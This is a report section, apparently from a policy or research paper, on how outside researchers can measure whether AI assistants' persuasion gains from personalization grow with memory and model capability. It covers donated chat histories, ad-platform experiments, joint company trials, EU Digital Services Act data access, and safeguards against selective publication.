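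Researchers can test how much this awareness matters by having all participants consent to the same range of conditions, then reminding a random half before the conversation that the assistant may be using their data to persuade them. If the gain from personalization grows by similar amounts with and without the reminder, it is more reasonable to expect similar growth among people who don't know they are being profiled. If the gain grows less with the reminder, consented studies probably underestimate what a covert persuader could achieve.

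## Working with data and systems that companies control

Researchers ran most of the trials described so far on chatbots they had set up themselves. The richest profiles and the most widely used memory systems belong to companies. Researchers outside those companies lack several things they need to measure whether gains from personalization grow:

| What outsiders lack | What they can't do without it |
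|---|---|
| Long chat histories | Test the richest profiles |
| The memory system that real users have | Measure what a product's own memory adds |
| The power to switch memory on or off at random for real users | Compare otherwise similar people with and without it |
| Old model versions | Measure growth with capability once a company has withdrawn the older model |
| Results of companies' internal tests | Find out what companies already know, including tests that found nothing |

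There are partial ways around each of these gaps, but none solves them all.

### Why a pasted profile is not a product's memory

Outside researchers usually access a commercial model through its developer interface, which lets them send text to the model without using the consumer app. They choose the model version, write the instructions and paste in a user profile. This makes the experiment well controlled, but what they test differs from what app users get.

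The model sees a pasted profile in full at every turn, whereas an app with memory selects which details to store and which of those to show the model. Suppose Ann told her assistant in March that her son has asthma, and in October she asks about a carbon tax. A researcher's summary of her chats would probably mention the asthma, which the model could use to make a health argument. If the app never stored that detail, the pasted profile would overstate the gain from the app's memory. But if the app found an old remark about her electricity bill that the summary left out, the profile would understate the gain.

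The app also adds the company's instructions and features such as web search. Ann may have more trust in an assistant she has used for a year than in a chatbot she first used in a survey.

Researchers can try to copy a company's memory system. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three open models imitate how ChatGPT saves memories, using examples from five users. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.70 on how closely their entries matched the meaning of ChatGPT's real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A copy like this may be good enough to study privacy risks, but it could easily miss the detail that makes one argument work better than another.

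An experiment through the developer interface can measure how much a particular model gains from a particular text about a person, but not how much a product gains from its memory.

### Donated chat histories

Users can obtain records that researchers can't. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT lets users export their data. In a data donation study, participants request their own records and pass them to researchers.

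Dash and colleagues used this method to study the memories ChatGPT saves. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use. The exported files record each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could trace each one to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, from 65 of the 80 participants.

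ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests worded differently. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, but still classified more than 95% of entries as automatic.

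The profile therefore depends heavily on the system that writes it. Users may know little about what it contains, so surveying them can't replace the records.

About 52% of the entries in the study by Dash and colleagues contained psychological information, most often about what the person wanted. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. Such information is closer to the values and personality traits that Teeny and Matz expected to be useful for tailoring than to the demographics used in most experiments. However, knowing that someone wants to change careers may be little help in predicting which argument for a carbon tax would persuade them.

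The entries were mostly accurate. GPT-4o classified 77% of them as stated or paraphrased by users and another 14% as following logically from what users had said. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Zaman and Hoque describe a more serious distortion, in which memory turned temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. A health argument tailored to an illness that someone doesn't have could be less persuasive.

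Donated histories could supply the fullest profile in an experiment where each profile adds information to the one before. All participants would donate their histories before random assignment, and one fixed model would summarize each one. The persuading model would receive no personal information, demographics, demographics plus saved memory entries, or all of these plus the history summary. Because the messages are dated, researchers could also randomly assign how far back the summary goes, such as one month, six months or the entire history. That would vary the amount of data without comparing light users with heavy users, who differ in many other ways.

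Running this experiment with an older and a newer model would measure all three kinds of growth using real chat records. The results would apply to people willing to donate their records, and the donors so far are not typical users (73% were men in the study by Dash and colleagues). The method also can't capture how a product selects memories during a conversation. Both studies reconstructed memory from individual saved notes, whereas ChatGPT's newer system continually combines information from many conversations in the background. Researchers would have to check whether an export includes this combined information.

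The number of donors is a bigger obstacle. If all 1,057 people in the larger study had two personalized and two generic conversations each, the experiment could reliably detect a gain of about 1.5 points, or growth in the gain of about 3 points between two models. This uses the earlier assumptions about repeated conversations. With 80 donors, the gain would have to grow by about 11 points for the experiment to detect the growth reliably.

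Zaman and Hoque's software also replaced names, locations and phone numbers with generic labels before the analysis. This was sensible because 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, but it removed details a persuader might have used, such as a person's location to choose a local example.

### Experiments through advertising systems

Advertising platforms let outsiders reach very large numbers of real users without the company's cooperation. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur et al., 2026) tested personalized ads on Meta's platforms, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write ads targeted at four demographic groups. The models adapted the tone and language, added themes relevant to the group, or emphasized different parts of the source material.

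Personalized ads did not get significantly more engagement than generic ones, and some strategies reduced engagement in some groups. Survey ratings of the ads sometimes differed from users' responses on the platform. These results are a reason not to assume that personalization works outside the laboratory. But the ads were tailored to groups rather than individuals, and engagement with an ad does not show that it changed anyone's opinion.

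The study also found that personalized wording could shift an ad's delivery toward the intended audience by up to 8%. The researchers hadn't asked Meta to target that audience, but Meta's system was choosing who saw each ad.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains how two ads with identical settings can reach different people, a problem known as divergent delivery. Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, an auction picks the most valuable ad for that user, based partly on a prediction of whether the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Giving Meta a fixed list of people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) found that the platform doesn't always show an ad to a random subset of the list.

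A difference in who sees each ad can look like a gain from personalization. Suppose older users click on 3% of ads and younger users on 1%, whatever the ads say. If a generic ad reaches equal numbers of both, 2% of viewers click. If the system shows an ad written for older people to an audience that is 58% older users, 2.16% click. Personalization seems to have raised the click rate by 8%, but the increase comes entirely from the older audience, since the wording had no effect on clicks.

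Divergent delivery can also make gains appear to grow when they haven't. If an older model's wording shifts the audience by only 2 percentage points, its ad gets 2.04%. The apparent gain then rises from 0.04 points with the older model to 0.16 with the newer one, only because the newer model's wording gives the delivery system stronger clues.

Adjusting for viewers' age would fix this example, but in practice the system uses far more information than advertisers can see. Researchers can instead randomly assign ads to whole areas. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) tested 1,152 ads on X this way, randomizing by ZIP code, and estimated their effects given the platform's delivery algorithm. This approach can show what happens when an advertiser runs one ad instead of another. But the algorithm still chooses who sees the ad within each area, so the result combines the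 effects of the message and its delivery.

To isolate the effect of the message, the company would have to randomly assign each user an ad and show it regardless of the company's predictions. Otherwise, researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to each ad, including those who never saw it, which greatly dilutes the measured effect.

Some researchers build a substitute for a company's product. *Ads that Talk Back*, for instance, studied personalized ads in the replies of a chatbot the researchers built themselves. They could control exactly who saw what, but their participants had no history with the chatbot.

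### Joint studies with companies

A joint study with a company is the most direct way to measure the effect of memory, because the company can randomly assign users to different versions of its product. DeepMind ran a five-day trial of this kind in-house. If the company won't change users' settings, researchers can use an encouragement design, in which they prompt a random group of users to change the settings themselves.

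OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint trial in 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so this correlation doesn't show that heavier use caused the loneliness.

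The trial shows that a company and a university can run a month-long experiment on a commercial assistant. It doesn't help measure whether the gain from personalization grows, because it didn't randomize memory or model generation, and it didn't measure persuasion. In a companion analysis, OpenAI ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations by ordinary users. This sample was far larger, but the analysis didn't randomly assign users to different conditions.

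With a platform's full cooperation, researchers can experiment on its ranking algorithm. In an earlier collaboration, Meta worked with outside academics before the 2020 American election on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One experiment included more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. For three months, a random group of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm. That group spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

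The project had strong safeguards for its time. The academics registered their plans in advance, took no payment from Meta and had the final say over what the papers said. But only Meta employees could work with the raw data. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, trusted the results but wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the project was "independence by permission" and shouldn't be a model for future collaborations. The academics depended on Meta to tell them what data existed and how its systems worked, and Meta could decide whether there would be another study.

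A later dispute shows why researchers need to know how a company changes its system during an experiment. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues argued in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in people's feeds. The control group had therefore seen an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the experiment. The comparison was still randomized, but its result may not apply to the ordinary algorithm. A trial of an assistant's memory would have the same problem if the company temporarily restricted political answers or changed what the assistant remembers.

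### Access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) could make researchers less dependent on companies' permission. Its Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Ohme and Seiling explain in *Finally, Access* (2026) that the article creates one route to publicly available data and another to non-public data. Private chats and internal tests fall under the non-public route, Article 40(4), which only researchers vetted by a regulator can use.

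The Digital Services Act now covers at least part of ChatGPT, which the European Commission has classified as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the decision took effect on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web.

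It is less clear whether researchers can request data about conversations that involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search are only part of its user base. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one. Researchers could make a similar argument about memory, particularly where it affects search answers.

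The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how researchers can request data and lists promising examples, including data used to personalize recommendations, logs of changes to content moderation systems, and results of A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a feature. If OpenAI has tested memory this way, vetted researchers might be able to see the results. Companies must also publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can request data the catalogues omit.

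Getting the data is difficult because applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections. Under guidance from the European Commission (2025), they must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content, submitted the day the application portal opened in October 2025. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. The team hadn't proved that its members were university researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure and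 involving the university's lawyers and data security staff from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Accounts conflict on whether regulators have approved any. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews. Less than two weeks later, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) cited a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, who said that regulators had not yet approved any Article 40(4) application. Either way, few if any researchers have obtained non-public data by this route.

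Tech Policy Press calculates that an application can take up to 175 working days, including time for the company to request changes and for mediation. A team that applied for ChatGPT data in January 2027 might therefore wait until the autumn. The rules could also change. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027.

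Even a successful application gives researchers only data that the company has. Article 40 doesn't let them require OpenAI to switch memory off for a random group, survey users about their opinions or keep an old model running. If OpenAI tested a memory feature by measuring how often people came back, the data would show its effect on use but not on persuasion. If the company released the feature to everyone in a country on the same day, there would be no randomized comparison.

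### Secrecy and selective publication

Companies have good reasons to restrict access to their data and systems. Chats can reveal illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names may not stop someone from recognizing who wrote them. Each additional copy of the chats is another target for hackers. Details of how a system's memory works could help competitors, or help attackers plant false information in it.

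These reasons justify controls on how researchers use the data, but they don't justify keeping results secret. Similarly, under the EU's regulation, commercial concerns can change how a company provides data but aren't automatic grounds for refusal. Bruns notes that platforms have called their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to customers.

If companies choose which results to publish, the evidence can be misleading even when every published test is sound. Suppose the true personalization gain is 0.43 points and a company runs many tests, each with a standard error of 0.4. About 19% of the tests will show a statistically significant gain. The average published gain will be about 1.0 point if the company publishes only those tests, and about 0.3 points if it publishes only the others.

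A company that sells advertising has a motive to publish evidence that personalization works, while one facing new regulation has a motive to publish evidence that it hardly matters. OpenAI may soon have both motives, since Vermeulen and Lemoine report that it is opening ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe. Growth estimates are especially vulnerable to selective publication because a company could publish an early test with a small gain and withhold a later one with a larger gain, or do the reverse.

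Legal access doesn't fully solve this problem, because companies supply the data themselves. Victor Alamercery of the European Commission said at a meeting in Paris that researchers need to check such data against other sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. For a chatbot, a few hundred users could donate their exported chat histories, and researchers could compare them with the company's records of the same conversations.

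### Safeguards for a joint study

To study growth in the personalization gain, researchers need little private information from the company. For each participant, they need the assigned group, the model version, the amount of stored information, and the before-and-after opinion ratings. They don't need the text of any chat.

This allows the partners to divide the work. The company runs the assistant and keeps the chats. An outside survey team records each person's opinions under a random code and doesn't show them to the company until the analysis is finished. Independent analysts then combine the chats and opinions in a secure data room, a protected system where they can run calculations but take out only approved results. The EU's regulation provides for such systems and bars companies from restricting researchers' analytical tools unless the terms of access explicitly allow it.

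The outside team should also generate the random assignment and keep a copy, so that the team can check whether the company gave each person the assigned version and whether anyone disappeared from the data. Access to a sample of consenting participants' chats would let the analysts confirm that memory was working.

The preregistration should also list every internal test the company has already run on the same question. Otherwise, the company could run ten private tests and invite academics to repeat only the one whose result it liked. The company should log all changes to the model, the memory system and its instructions during the trial, because outsiders may not notice them.

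The company and the academics have to agree on publication rights before anyone sees the results. A reasonable contract gives the company a fixed period, such as 30 days, to identify private information or security risks, but no power to block or rewrite the findings. If the company stops the study early, the academics should be free to say so and to publish what they have. If a foundation or public agency funded the academics, their pay would not depend on the company, though the company could still refuse to take part in the next study.

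The contract should also require the company to keep both model versions and an unchanged copy of the memory software running until the last follow-up, and preferably long enough for another team to repeat the experiment.
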